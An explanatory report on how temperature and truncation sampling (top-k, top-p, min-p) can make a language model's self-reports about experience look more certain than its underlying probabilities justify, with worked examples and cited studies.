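# How temperature and truncation sampling can make AI self-reports look more certain than they are

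## How does a language model arrive at one answer about itself?

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that could come next. A separate procedure, called the sampler, uses those probabilities to pick the next piece, usually with some randomness, and the reply is built one piece at a time. When a model makes a statement about its own states, nature or workings, that statement is called a self-report. Two of the sampler's settings, temperature and truncation, can make self-reports look more certain than the model's probabilities justify.

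A user who asks a chatbot once whether it has experiences may get a flat no. In the study *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a typical one: "As an AI language model, I do not have direct subjective experience". The sentence contains no hedge, so the user may take it for the model's settled view. That may be right, but a model whose replies leave the question open one time in five could produce the same sentence, and a single reply is not enough to distinguish that model from one with a settled view. This report uses "apparent conviction" to mean the impression of a settled view that a reader gets from one firm answer or from many identical ones.

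### From scores to a reply

The pieces of text are tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, and a model's vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. For each token in the vocabulary the network computes a raw score, which engineers call a logit. Logits can be positive or negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

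pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and K is the size of the vocabulary. Every token gets a probability above zero, and the probabilities sum to one.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The exponentials of these scores are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. Dividing each by their total, 19.125, gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. In the paper, the tokens are actions for a customer-support program, but they could equally be possible openings of a reply to "Do you have experiences?", such as "No", "I", "That" and "Yes".

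The computer then picks one of the four tokens at random, weighted by probability. If the four probabilities are placed end to end on a line from 0 to 1, "No" covers 0 to 0.637, "I" covers 0.637 to 0.839, "That" covers 0.839 to 0.981, and "Yes" covers the rest. The computer generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. For example, the reply starts with "I" if the number is 0.71 and with "No" if it is 0.30.

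The deliberate randomness comes from this draw. Given the same text and running conditions, the network computes the same scores every time, so Hydari and Iqbal consider it imprecise to call a model inherently random. Two people can ask the same network the same question in the same words and get opposite answers because the sampler drew different numbers.

The chosen token then joins the text, and the network computes new scores for the next token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "the" has a probability of 0.33 after "So long and thanks for", which rises to 0.77 once the sampler adds "all". Each chosen token changes the probabilities for the next, so a reply that happens to open with "No" continues very differently from one that opens with "That". The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

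### Adding up the replies

Many different replies amount to the same thing. "No, I don't" and "I do not have experiences" share hardly a word, yet both deny. The stance of a reply is what it amounts to once one ignores the wording: it affirms, denies or leaves open. The answer distribution is the probability of each stance over all the replies a model could give to one prompt. To find the probability of a stance, add up the probabilities of all the replies that take it:

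P(s | x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every reply y whose stance is s

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

In these formulas, x is the prompt, s is a stance, y is a complete reply, and y₁, y₂, y₃ are its tokens in order. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) defines the same sum for mathematics problems, where many chains of reasoning lead to one final answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to clusters of replies that share a meaning.

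We can extend the toy example to full replies by assuming that each of the four opening tokens leads to only a few of them. The numbers are invented.

| Reply | Probability | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| No, I don't. | 0.637 × 1 = 0.637 | denies |
| I do not have experiences. | 0.202 × 0.5 = 0.101 | denies |
| I am not sure. | 0.202 × 0.4 = 0.081 | leaves open |
| I do, in some sense. | 0.202 × 0.1 = 0.020 | affirms |
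| That is an open question. | 0.142 × 0.9 = 0.128 | leaves open |
| That is not something I have. | 0.142 × 0.1 = 0.014 | denies |
| Yes, I do. | 0.019 × 1 = 0.019 | affirms |

The total probability is 0.752 for denial, 0.209 for leaving the question open, and 0.039 for affirmation. About three in four users get a denial, usually a blunt one, and they can't tell from its text that the model gives a different kind of answer about a quarter of the time. Judging by the first token alone would also underestimate affirmation. "Yes" has a probability of 0.019, but affirmation is about twice as likely because some affirmations begin with "I".

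Nobody can compute this sum for a real model. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows up to 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens. Samanta and colleagues therefore estimate the probability by drawing independent replies to the same prompt and measuring the share that reach the most common answer. This share approaches the true probability as the number of replies grows. For self-reports, somebody also has to sort each reply into a stance, which takes judgement in borderline cases such as "I'm not sure the question applies to me".

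When the whole answer fits into one token, its probability can be read directly. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) did this by instructing models to answer only "Yes" or "No". They asked 51 general questions about the model's own consciousness, for example whether it has subjective experiences. With no reasoning step before the answer, "Yes" had a mean probability of 0.12 in Alibaba's Qwen3-32b, 0.22 in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 0.23 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. "No" was therefore much more likely on average, but the probability of "Yes" was not negligible and varied a lot from question to question (the standard deviations run from 0.19 to 0.31). The yes-or-no format also prevents models from leaving the question open, and much of the probability might otherwise go to such answers.

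In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight models to rate, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, and averaged the ten digits weighted by their probabilities. When they kept only the most probable digit, the 32,000 answers clustered on a few values. Most of the spread had been in the probabilities, which a reader can't see from one answer.

### What "firm" can mean

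People call an answer firm when its wording has no hedges, when repeated asking keeps producing the same stance, or when they believe the model's probabilities heavily favor one stance. Each of these can be true without the others.

Wording is the easiest to observe and probably the least informative. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, gave it a definition: the decisiveness of an assertion is the probability that a reader would assign to its being true, judging by the text alone. They compared this with how well the model's answers agreed with one another. For each factual question they took one answer, drew twenty more, and computed

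confidence = 1 − (share of the twenty answers that contradict the first)

When simply told to answer, none of the Gemini and GPT models tested hedged at all, even on questions where the twenty further answers conflicted. Newer models do only slightly better. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports typical scores of 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 means that a model's wording perfectly tracks the agreement among its answers, and 0.5 is what a model gets if its wording ignores that agreement. These results concern facts with known answers, such as birth dates, but it is hard to see why wording would be a better guide on questions about experience.

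Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help much either. Its stated confidence is another self-report, drawn by the same sampler. Zhang and colleagues had 30 models answer classification questions and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10, then compared each rating with the probability the model had given to its answer. The average correlation was 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none.

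Recurrence, or how often a stance appears across repeated samples, is better evidence, but it depends on both the network and the sampler. A low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and truncation removes unlikely ones, so either setting can make a majority stance recur more often without changing the network's scores. Small samples also mislead. In the toy example, five replies would all be denials about 24% of the time even if neither setting altered the probabilities.

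The remaining question is how probable the stance is before the sampler alters anything. The reference distribution, which is the model's distribution at temperature 1 with no truncation, provides a fixed point of comparison. One reason to use temperature 1 is that the softmax then works on the network's scores unchanged, as both *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) and the University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026) point out. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), a questionnaire study of 41 models, used the same temperature for its 22,140 calls, partly so that the results would describe more than each model's single most likely answer. However, it took only one reply per item, so each individual score still depends partly on chance.

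The reference distribution shows how much the sampler changes a model's answers. If a stance has a probability of 75% in the reference distribution but recurs in 99% of replies under an app's settings, the difference comes from the sampler. Calling the distribution a "reference" does not imply that it reveals a hidden true opinion. Zhang and colleagues warn that softmax probabilities are imperfect and often badly calibrated.

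### What happens before the sampler acts

Sometimes there is no such difference, and the answer is still firm. The sampler works only with the probabilities it receives, which training and the prompt have already shaped.

Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages of training. A model first learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good responses, on pairs of responses where people or another model preferred one, and on reasoning problems with checkable answers. These later stages tend to narrow the model's probability distribution. Yona, Geva and Matias cite growing evidence that these stages make models markedly more overconfident than versions trained only to predict text, and Zhang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models often put nearly all the probability on one answer. Developers also have views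 on what a model should output about itself. Kaiser and Enderby note that OpenAI, in its published specification, asks the assistant to make no confident claim either way about its own consciousness. The GPT-OSS models still mostly deny being conscious, though it is unclear whether the specification covers them.

The prompt can matter just as much. When Kaiser and Enderby told Qwen3-32b to answer "Yes" to everything, the probability of "Yes" to questions about its own consciousness rose to roughly 1, enough to produce unanimous answers without adjusting the temperature. A subtler prompt, which directed the model's attention to its own processing, raised the mean probability of "Yes" from 0.05 to 0.31, mostly because the answers to a handful of questions flipped. After a similar prompt, GPT-4o, which gave the flat denial quoted earlier, wrote of "a conscious experience rooted in the present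 moment." Every answer distribution therefore applies only to one model and one prompt, including any instructions from the app's operator that the user never sees.

None of this settles whether a self-report is true. A model can learn from human writing how people describe their inner lives and reproduce those descriptions without having any such states, so the philosopher Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that apparent self-reports cannot be taken at face value. Denials are no more reliable, since training can instil those too. Kaiser and Enderby found no clear sign that the denials they collected were lies, but they add that a model that is not lying can still lack accurate knowledge of itself. Reading the whole distribution does not solve the problem either. Martorell and Bianchi did this and compared the ratings with measurements of the corresponding states inside the network,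 taken just before the question. Even where the two were reliably and positively related, the internal measurement accounted for only 2% of the variation in the ratings.

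## How does a low temperature turn a narrow majority into a firm answer?

Temperature is a number, written T, by which the sampler divides every score before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

A temperature of 1 gives the reference distribution. Dividing the scores by a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between them, which makes the probabilities more lopsided. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 doubles the four scores to 5, 2.7, 2 and −2. The probability of "No" rises from 0.637 to 0.869, and that of "Yes" falls from 0.019 to 0.0008.

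The formula also works without the scores. Dividing a score by T has the same effect as raising its exponential to the power 1/T, and each probability is one of those exponentials divided by a total that all tokens share. The total cancels, which leaves

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / [p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + … + p_K^(1/T)]

Applying a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling. Suppose a model must answer "Yes" or "No" to a question about its experiences and gives "No" a probability of 0.55. The squares of 0.55 and 0.45 are 0.3025 and 0.2025, so rescaling gives "No" a probability of 0.599.

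### What happens to a split between two answers

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. Rescaling leaves that ratio alone, so the only thing temperature does to the odds is raise them to the power 1/T. Taking logarithms turns the power into a division:

ln[p(T) / (1 − p(T))] = ln[p / (1 − p)] / T

For a 55/45 split, the odds are 1.22 and the log-odds are 0.20. Dividing by T = 0.1 raises the log-odds to 2.0, a probability of 88%. The table applies this rule to three splits, assuming that a single token determines the stance.

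| Temperature | Majority in a 55/45 split | Majority in a 70/30 split | Minority in a 98/2 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 70% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 57% | 77% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 84% | 0.04% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 98.6% | about 1 in 280 million |
| 0.1 | 88% | 99.98% | practically 0 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, so at that setting software simply picks the most probable token every time. This is called greedy decoding, and it is the limit that the other rows approach.

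Moderate temperatures barely change a near-even split, because its log-odds are close to zero and stay close to zero when divided by 0.7 or 0.5. At T = 0.7, a user would get "No" 57% of the time instead of 55%, and would never notice the difference. But lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 turns the same 55/45 split from a slight lead into what most people would call a settled answer. An exact tie stays a tie at every temperature above 0.

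As the temperature falls, rare replies shrink much sooner than large minorities do. A temperature of 0.7 takes only two points from the 45% minority, but it cuts a 2% reply to a fifth of its former frequency, and 0.5 cuts it to about a fiftieth. At moderate settings, then, the main distortion is the loss of unusual answers. The temperature at which a majority reaches a given share equals its log-odds at T = 1 divided by the log-odds of that share. A 90/10 split becomes 95/5 at a temperature of about 0.75, a 70/30 split at 0.29, and a 55/45 split at 0.07.

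The effect is more striking when the question is asked repeatedly. With a 70/30 split at T = 1, ten separate draws all give the majority answer about 3% of the time. At T = 0.2, all ten give it about 87% of the time. A reader who sees ten denials in a row will probably conclude that the model has a fixed view.

Experiments on choices and opinions have produced the same sharpening. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, asked GPT-4o to choose between two brands of diapers, or neither, 1,000 times at each of 16 prices. They then varied the temperature at a price where one brand already led, and the answers overrepresented that brand when T was below 1. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), two models simulated survey respondents. For several questions, nearly all the answers at low temperatures were the same option, while answers at higher temperatures were considerably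 more spread out.

A low temperature can badly distort statistics that depend on the spread of the answers. The usual effect size in psychology divides the difference between two groups by the variation within them, so shrinking the variation inflates the effect size. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) reports that when models took the place of human participants at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, twelve effect sizes exceeded 4, and the largest was 21.6. None exceeded 2 in Many Labs, the project that had repeated the same kind of studies with people. Comparing a model's self-reports under two different prompts at a low temperature risks the same error, because a small shift in probability can look enormous when the answers to each prompt barely vary.

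### How the majority can lose

Besides exaggerating a real majority, a low temperature can create a false one, because it acts on tokens regardless of their meaning. Two openings that lead to the same stance compete for probability with each other just as they do with openings that lead to the opposite stance.

Suppose a model has four possible replies when asked whether it has experiences. One is a denial with a probability of 40%, and the other three are differently worded affirmations with 20% each. Suppose also that the first token determines which reply the model gives. Affirmation then has a 60% majority. A temperature of 0.5 squares the four probabilities to 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives denial 0.16/0.28, or 57%. Denial rises to 91% at T = 0.2 and 100% with greedy decoding. Someone who asked the question fifty times at T = 0 would get fifty denials,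 even though the model affirms having experiences 60% of the time at T = 1.

The point at which the majority flips depends on two numbers. Let the single wording be r times as probable as each of its rivals, and let there be k rivals of equal probability. Its share at temperature T is

r^(1/T) / [r^(1/T) + k]

This exceeds one half when T is below ln r / ln k. In the example, r is 2 and k is 3, so the reversal happens at about T = 0.63, which is not an extreme setting.

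Real answers split unevenly across wordings. Sun and Zhang counted the openings that led GPT-4o to a brand, and the ten most common covered about 95% of the 16,000 replies. Six of them led to one brand and four to the other. In self-reports, a low temperature is most likely to favor a stock phrase. If training has taught a model one standard denial, while its hedged and affirmative replies begin in many different ways, a low temperature favors the denial partly because its wording is standard. A model with a standard hedge would hedge more often at a low temperature for the same reason.

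Mathematics and coding questions, which have right or wrong answers, offer a parallel. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) tested four models, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. At T = 0 a model produces only one answer, so its success rate on a question is either 0 or 1. For a common group of fairly easy questions that answer was wrong, yet with a little randomness the model was right much of the time. This could happen if most of the probability was on correct answers but was split among several openings, or if a bad token early in the answer was slightly more likely than the alternatives. The success rates alone don't show which explanation is right. Either way, the T = 0 answer to these questions was a poor guide to what the model usually produced when sampling was even slightly random.

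### What fifty identical answers are worth

Suppose someone asks a model fifty times whether it has experiences, using greedy decoding, and gets fifty denials. How much can they infer from this about the reference distribution?

Suppose two models answer a question with a single "Yes" or "No", and at T = 1 the first says "No" 51% of the time and the second 99% of the time. The second model would give fifty denials in a row about 61% of the time, while the first would have about a 2 in a thousand trillion chance of doing so. Fifty denials would therefore be overwhelming evidence against the near-even split. At T = 0, both models almost always give fifty denials, so the same result doesn't help tell them apart. The first answer shows which token has the highest score, and the other forty-nine only repeat that information.

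Survey statisticians have a formula for this loss of information, called the design effect. If n answers belong to the same group and ρ is the correlation among them, the n answers are worth

n / [1 + ρ(n − 1)]

independent ones. When ρ is 0 the answers are worth n, and when ρ is 1 they are worth a single answer. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, applied the formula to twenty models that chose between two defensible courses of action in 225 short scenarios. They put each scenario to each model 30 or 50 times at T = 0. The typical model agreed with itself about 99.5% of the time, and six models never varied. The median ρ was 0.985, at which fifty answers are worth 1.01. Each model had given between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers, and these were worth between 214 and 296, or roughly one per scenario. Didenko and colleagues accordingly used each scenario, and not each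 answer, as their unit of analysis.

Other researchers also discount agreement at T = 0. Samanta and colleagues write that greedy decoding "trivially approaches perfect consistency", and they propose a stricter test in which a self-consistent model should keep reaching the same answer at high temperatures, where its chains of reasoning differ. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise used a positive temperature when putting a 62-item political questionnaire to models, because repeats with deterministic decoding would reveal nothing about how variable the responses are. *Reliability Under Randomness* ran the greedy setting once and the other settings four times, since further greedy runs would only have repeated the first. Its consistency chart nevertheless shows a perfect score for greedy decoding, which it describes as "as expected".

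Some studies treat agreement between low-temperature answers as a sign of reliability. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which examined whether models refuse harmful requests consistently, calls a single greedy answer "already reliable" because it matched the verdict of five runs 98.7% of the time. That figure helps show how many runs one needs at a fixed setting, but the five runs were also greedy, so it only compares greedy answers with each other. At T = 1, a single answer matched the five-run verdict 90.3% of the time, which gives more information about how evenly the model's probabilities were divided.

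*LLM4Trust* (2026), a paper on using models to evaluate trust, reports fewer discrepancies at lower temperatures across five runs of a task at each setting, and uses this to justify setting the temperature to 0. That may be sensible for a product that has to behave the same way every day. As evidence about the model, the result is circular, because lowering the temperature reduces discrepancies in any model. The same experiments showed no clear relationship between temperature and accuracy.

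*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested models on multi-step tasks. At T = 0, Claude and Gemini followed a single sequence of actions on each task, while Llama averaged 2.3 different ones. The paper suggests that model architecture matters beyond sampling noise. That may be so, but small variations can also survive at T = 0 because of hardware and serving software, which differ between models too. Consistency also didn't guarantee correctness, since the models were consistent but wrong on 5.5% to 10% of tasks.

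### Why many results survive a change of temperature

Studies often reach the same conclusions at different temperatures, which is surprising if low temperatures distort answers this much. Didenko and colleagues compared T = 0 with vendor-recommended temperatures for eleven of the models they studied and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), the averages and spreads of simulated survey answers hardly changed across three temperatures. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) used 500 survey questions to test whether six models shifted their answers more for a right-leaning questioner than for a left-leaning one. The estimates from greedy decoding were within about 0.02 of those at T = 1, and usually slightly larger.

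These studies report averages over many questions, and an average can stay the same while the individual answers change. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates this for true-or-false questions with one-token answers. In the example, the probability of a correct answer at T = 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Greedy decoding rounds each probability to 0 or 1. As many questions round up as round down, so the average score stays at one half. But the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, because even questions with a probability near one half now look like certain successes or failures.

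The average stays the same after rounding only because the probabilities are balanced around one half. In Miller's second example, they run from 1/3 to 1, so more of them round up than down, and the average rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

Self-reports are seldom evenly split between "Yes" and "No". If GPT-OSS-20B had given "Yes" its mean probability of 0.23 on every one of Kaiser and Enderby's 51 questions, greedy decoding would have produced 51 denials. The real probabilities varied, so a few answers might come out as "Yes", but greedy decoding would still tend to favor the answer that was already ahead overall.

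In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models predicted how people in different countries would answer survey questions. Lowering the temperature changed the average predicted answer as well as the spread, and made the predictions less accurate with every prompting method tested.

A second, simpler reason why results survive a change in temperature is that some distributions, like those Zhang and colleagues often found in instruction-tuned models, are already so lopsided at T = 1 that lowering the temperature barely changes them. This would also fit the near-identical results in the survey studies. Finding out which explanation applies requires looking at the individual questions at T = 1.

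*Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) includes a check of this kind. Its main analyses mostly rest on one answer per prompt at T = 0, so the researchers also drew twenty answers per prompt at T = 1 from the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and estimated the probability of each choice. The model's undue reliance on information linked to group membership remained clear, at 16.7 percentage points. This supports the study's overall conclusion, but a single answer at T = 0 still does not show how strongly the model favored it.

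### The case for a low temperature

Researchers have good reasons to set the temperature to 0, and the first is replication. Under fixed conditions, greedy decoding gives the same output every time, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, so another laboratory can check a result word for word. A single reproducible answer is also arguably better than a single random draw, and *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a practical guide to collecting word ratings from models, recommends T = 0 when repeated runs aren't feasible.

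Greedy decoding also seems to show a model's most likely reply. Someone who wants to know what the model "thinks" may regard less likely replies as noise, and a low temperature as a way to remove that noise and leave the model's best answer. Less likely replies are sometimes noise. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, a base model with no instruction tuning solved 5.8% of arithmetic problems with greedy decoding and 3.8% at T = 1.

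However, the researchers could tell that the extra variety was mostly error because the arithmetic problems had known solutions. The two instruction-tuned models in the same study did no worse at T = 1. Questions about experience have no known correct answers, so nobody can say in advance whether a 20% share of "I am not sure" is an accident or the model's most accurate answer. A researcher who removes those responses is treating them as accidents without evidence.

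Greedy decoding doesn't always give the most likely answer. It picks the most likely token at each step, and the example with three affirmative wordings shows that this can lead to a stance that isn't the most likely one. Even when it does find the most likely stance, it doesn't show how large the margin was. Sun and Zhang illustrate this with two imaginary price cuts for a brand of diapers. The first raises the probability that a model chooses the brand from 0.49 to 0.51, and the greedy answer switches. The second raises it from 0.01 to 0.49, and the greedy answer stays the same. A reader who saw only the answers would think that the first cut had mattered and the second had not. Rewording a self-report question could mislead a reader in the same way, because the answer could flip from "No" to "Yes" after a change of two percentage points or stay "No" after a change of 48.

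Discarding the margin reduces accuracy in areas where researchers can check it. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared taking the most probable score from a model that grades text with averaging all the scores weighted by their probabilities. The average did better in 92 of 120 cases. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), also on grading, turning off sampling made the ratings repeatable but less accurate when compared with human judgments.

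Replicating a self-report need not mean getting the same words twice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bitwise determinism, where every run gives an identical output, from distributional reproducibility, where individual outputs differ but their frequencies stay stable. The paper accepts that bitwise determinism is valuable for debugging and for some audits. For a claim about how a model tends to describe itself, distributional reproducibility is the more relevant standard, so another laboratory should find the same share of denials, within sampling error. The paper is a polemic against deterministic output in general, but one can accept this distinction without accepting the rest of its argument.

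Researchers can sometimes get a repeatable answer and also record the margin behind it. The psycholinguistics guide describes a setup with T = 0, which makes the answer about as repeatable as the system allows, in which the researcher also records the log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the leading tokens. Miller likewise recommends reading the token probabilities wherever an evaluation permits, and otherwise drawing several answers per question without lowering the temperature. To estimate GPT-4o's sensitivity to price within 10%, Sun and Zhang needed 5 runs per price when they used the probabilities and 93 when they counted answers. However, they worked at T = 1 and had to locate the token that settled each choice. Such a token may be hard to identify in a free-form reply about experience.

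## How do top-k, top-p and min-p remove rare replies?

At any temperature above 0, every token keeps some chance of appearing, however small. Truncation takes that chance away from some tokens. At each step it sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to one:

qᵢ = pᵢ / S if the rule keeps token i, and 0 otherwise

Here S is the total probability of the tokens the rule keeps. Top-k, top-p and min-p differ only in how they choose those tokens.

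Suppose a model has written "As for experience, I" and gives the next token these invented probabilities: "don't" 62%, "can't" 22%, "am" 9%, "may" 4%, "do" 2%, and all other tokens together 1%. This is a fork, a point in a reply where the choice of the next token largely decides the stance. "Don't" and "can't" mostly lead to denials, and "may" leaves the question open. "Do" begins an experience claim, which is a self-report that affirms feelings, awareness or subjective experience. "Am" could lead to a denial ("an AI without feelings") or an experience claim ("aware of something").

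### Where the rules came from

Truncation began as a repair for incoherent text. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, trained models to write short stories from prompts that users had posted on Reddit. Beam search, a method that looks for high-probability sequences, produced short and generic sentences. Fully random sampling had the opposite problem. It sometimes picked a very unlikely word, and the model then had to continue from a mistake unlike anything in its training data. Fan and colleagues therefore sampled from only the ten likeliest words at each step, out of a vocabulary of about 105,000. This is top-k sampling with k = 10:

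1. Sort the tokens by probability.
2. Keep the k likeliest and remove the rest.

A year later, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) examined the problem in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave the model the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and sampled from its unaltered probabilities. The continuation soon turned to "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a director who complained to Sky News about lunch. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but that together come up too often. If the tail holds just 1% of the probability at every step, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of containing at least one tail token.

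Lowering the temperature shrinks the tail, but Holtzman and colleagues found that it also made the text repetitive. They were not satisfied with top-k either, because no single k suits every context. Where hundreds of words would be reasonable, a small k makes the text bland. Where only one or two words fit, a large k lets in bad candidates, and the rescaling then makes those candidates likelier than before. Their own rule, top-p or nucleus sampling, lets the number of candidates vary:

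1. Sort the tokens by probability.
2. Add up the probabilities from the top until the total reaches at least p.
3. Keep the tokens counted so far and remove the rest.

Min-p came from hobbyists. A note in the code of llama.cpp, a free program for running models on one's own computer, credits a developer called kalomaze with introducing it as an alternative to top-p. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, then described the rule formally and tested it. It works as follows:

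1. Find the probability of the likeliest token.
2. Multiply it by a chosen fraction, usually between 0.05 and 0.1.
3. Keep every token whose probability is at least that product.

Min-p addresses a problem with high temperature, which flattens the distribution so much that top-p keeps unlikely tokens. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, a sentence about rainbows should end with "light", which has a probability of 98.3% at T = 1 but only 34.4% at T = 3. At T = 3, top-p still allowed "water", "a" and "moisture", while min-p kept only "light" and "sunlight". On school arithmetic at T = 1.5, the model Mistral 7B solved 18.4% of problems with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. At T = 0.7, the two rules did about equally well. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) disputes min-p's claimed benefits for text quality, but not which tokens it removes.

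### What each rule does at the fork

The table shows the probabilities at the fork after each rule has acted, with the temperature at 1.

| Next token | Before truncation | Top-k of 3 | Top-p of 0.95 | Min-p of 0.05 | Min-p of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| don't | 62% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 63.9% | 66.7% |
| can't | 22% | 23.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 23.7% |
| am | 9% | 9.7% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.7% |
| may | 4% | 0 | 4.1% | 4.1% | 0 |
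| do | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| others | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-k of 3 keeps the first three tokens. Top-p of 0.95 keeps the first four, because the running total is 62%, 84%, 93% and then 97%, which passes 95% at the fourth token. Min-p of 0.05 removes tokens with a probability below 5% of 62%, which is 3.1%, so it keeps "may" and removes "do". Min-p of 0.1 raises the threshold to 6.2% and removes "may" as well.

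All three methods remove "Do" here, but they would keep it with a top-k of 5, a top-p of 0.98 or a min-p of 0.03. Its removal therefore depends on settings that somebody chose, often for other reasons such as readable prose. In the table, the denials gain only a few points, which is a smaller change than the loss of some kinds of answer a reader could otherwise see.

The rules also differ in how much they can remove. Before any temperature adjustment, top-p never removes more than 1 − p of the probability at a step, which is 5% here. Top-k has no such limit, and neither does min-p, because it tests each token separately, regardless of the rejected tokens' combined probability. As an extreme example, suppose a model gives one stock denial a probability of 30% and spreads the other 70% evenly over 35 different openings, at 2% each. Min-p of 0.1 sets the threshold at 3% and removes all 35. Every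 reply then begins with the stock denial, although 70% would have begun differently without truncation. Truncation, like a low temperature, takes no account of what the tokens mean.

For the same reason, truncation can remove the token that most obviously expresses a stance without removing the stance itself. Suppose a fifth of the replies beginning "I am" go on to affirm experience. Before truncation, these make up 1.8% of all replies and those beginning "I do" make up another 2%, so experience claims have a probability of 3.8% (if no other tokens lead to them). Top-p of 0.95 removes "do" but keeps "am", which lowers the probability to about 1.9%. A reader who samples often enough would still see some experience claims, but they would all begin "I am".

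### Why the order matters

Most software applies temperature and truncation together, and users can stack several truncation rules. Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive* on samplers warns that the order of these steps affects the final distribution.

At the fork, a temperature of 0.7 changes the probabilities to about 75.7%, 17.2%, 4.8%, 1.5%, 0.6% and 0.2%. If top-p of 0.95 is applied next, it keeps only the first three tokens, which total 97.7%, and removes "may". If top-p is applied first, to the original probabilities, it keeps four tokens, and temperature then reduces "may" to 1.5%, or about one reply in 66. The order of the two steps therefore determines whether "may" can appear at all, even when the settings are identical.

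Lowering the temperature first also lets top-p remove tokens that held more than 5% of the probability in the reference distribution. At T = 0.7, the removed tokens held 7%. At T = 0.5, they held 16%, and only "don't" and "can't" remain. At T = 0.2, only "don't" remains, which amounts to greedy decoding.

For min-p the effect has a simple formula. Temperature raises the ratio between two probabilities to the power 1/T, so a token passes a min-p fraction m after temperature only if

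pᵢ / p_max ≥ m^T

where both probabilities are the original ones. With m = 0.05 and T = 0.7, the bar is 12% of the likeliest token's probability and no longer 5%. Top-k gives the same tokens in either order, because temperature never changes their ranking.

Popular programs apply temperature and these filters in different orders. vLLM, which many organisations use to serve models, applies temperature first, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. The library mistral.rs also starts with temperature, followed by top-k and then top-p or min-p, according to its *Sampling parameters* page. llama.cpp applies top-k, top-p and min-p in that order, then temperature, according to the manual page for Debian's package of its server, *llama-server*. The defaults listed there are k = 40, p = 0.95, a min-p of 0.05 and a temperature of 0.8.

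With these defaults, "may" has a probability of 2.3% at the fork. If the same settings are applied in vLLM's order, its probability is zero, because the temperature pushes it below the min-p threshold. Two laboratories could therefore run the same open model with the same published settings and disagree about whether it ever hedges this way.

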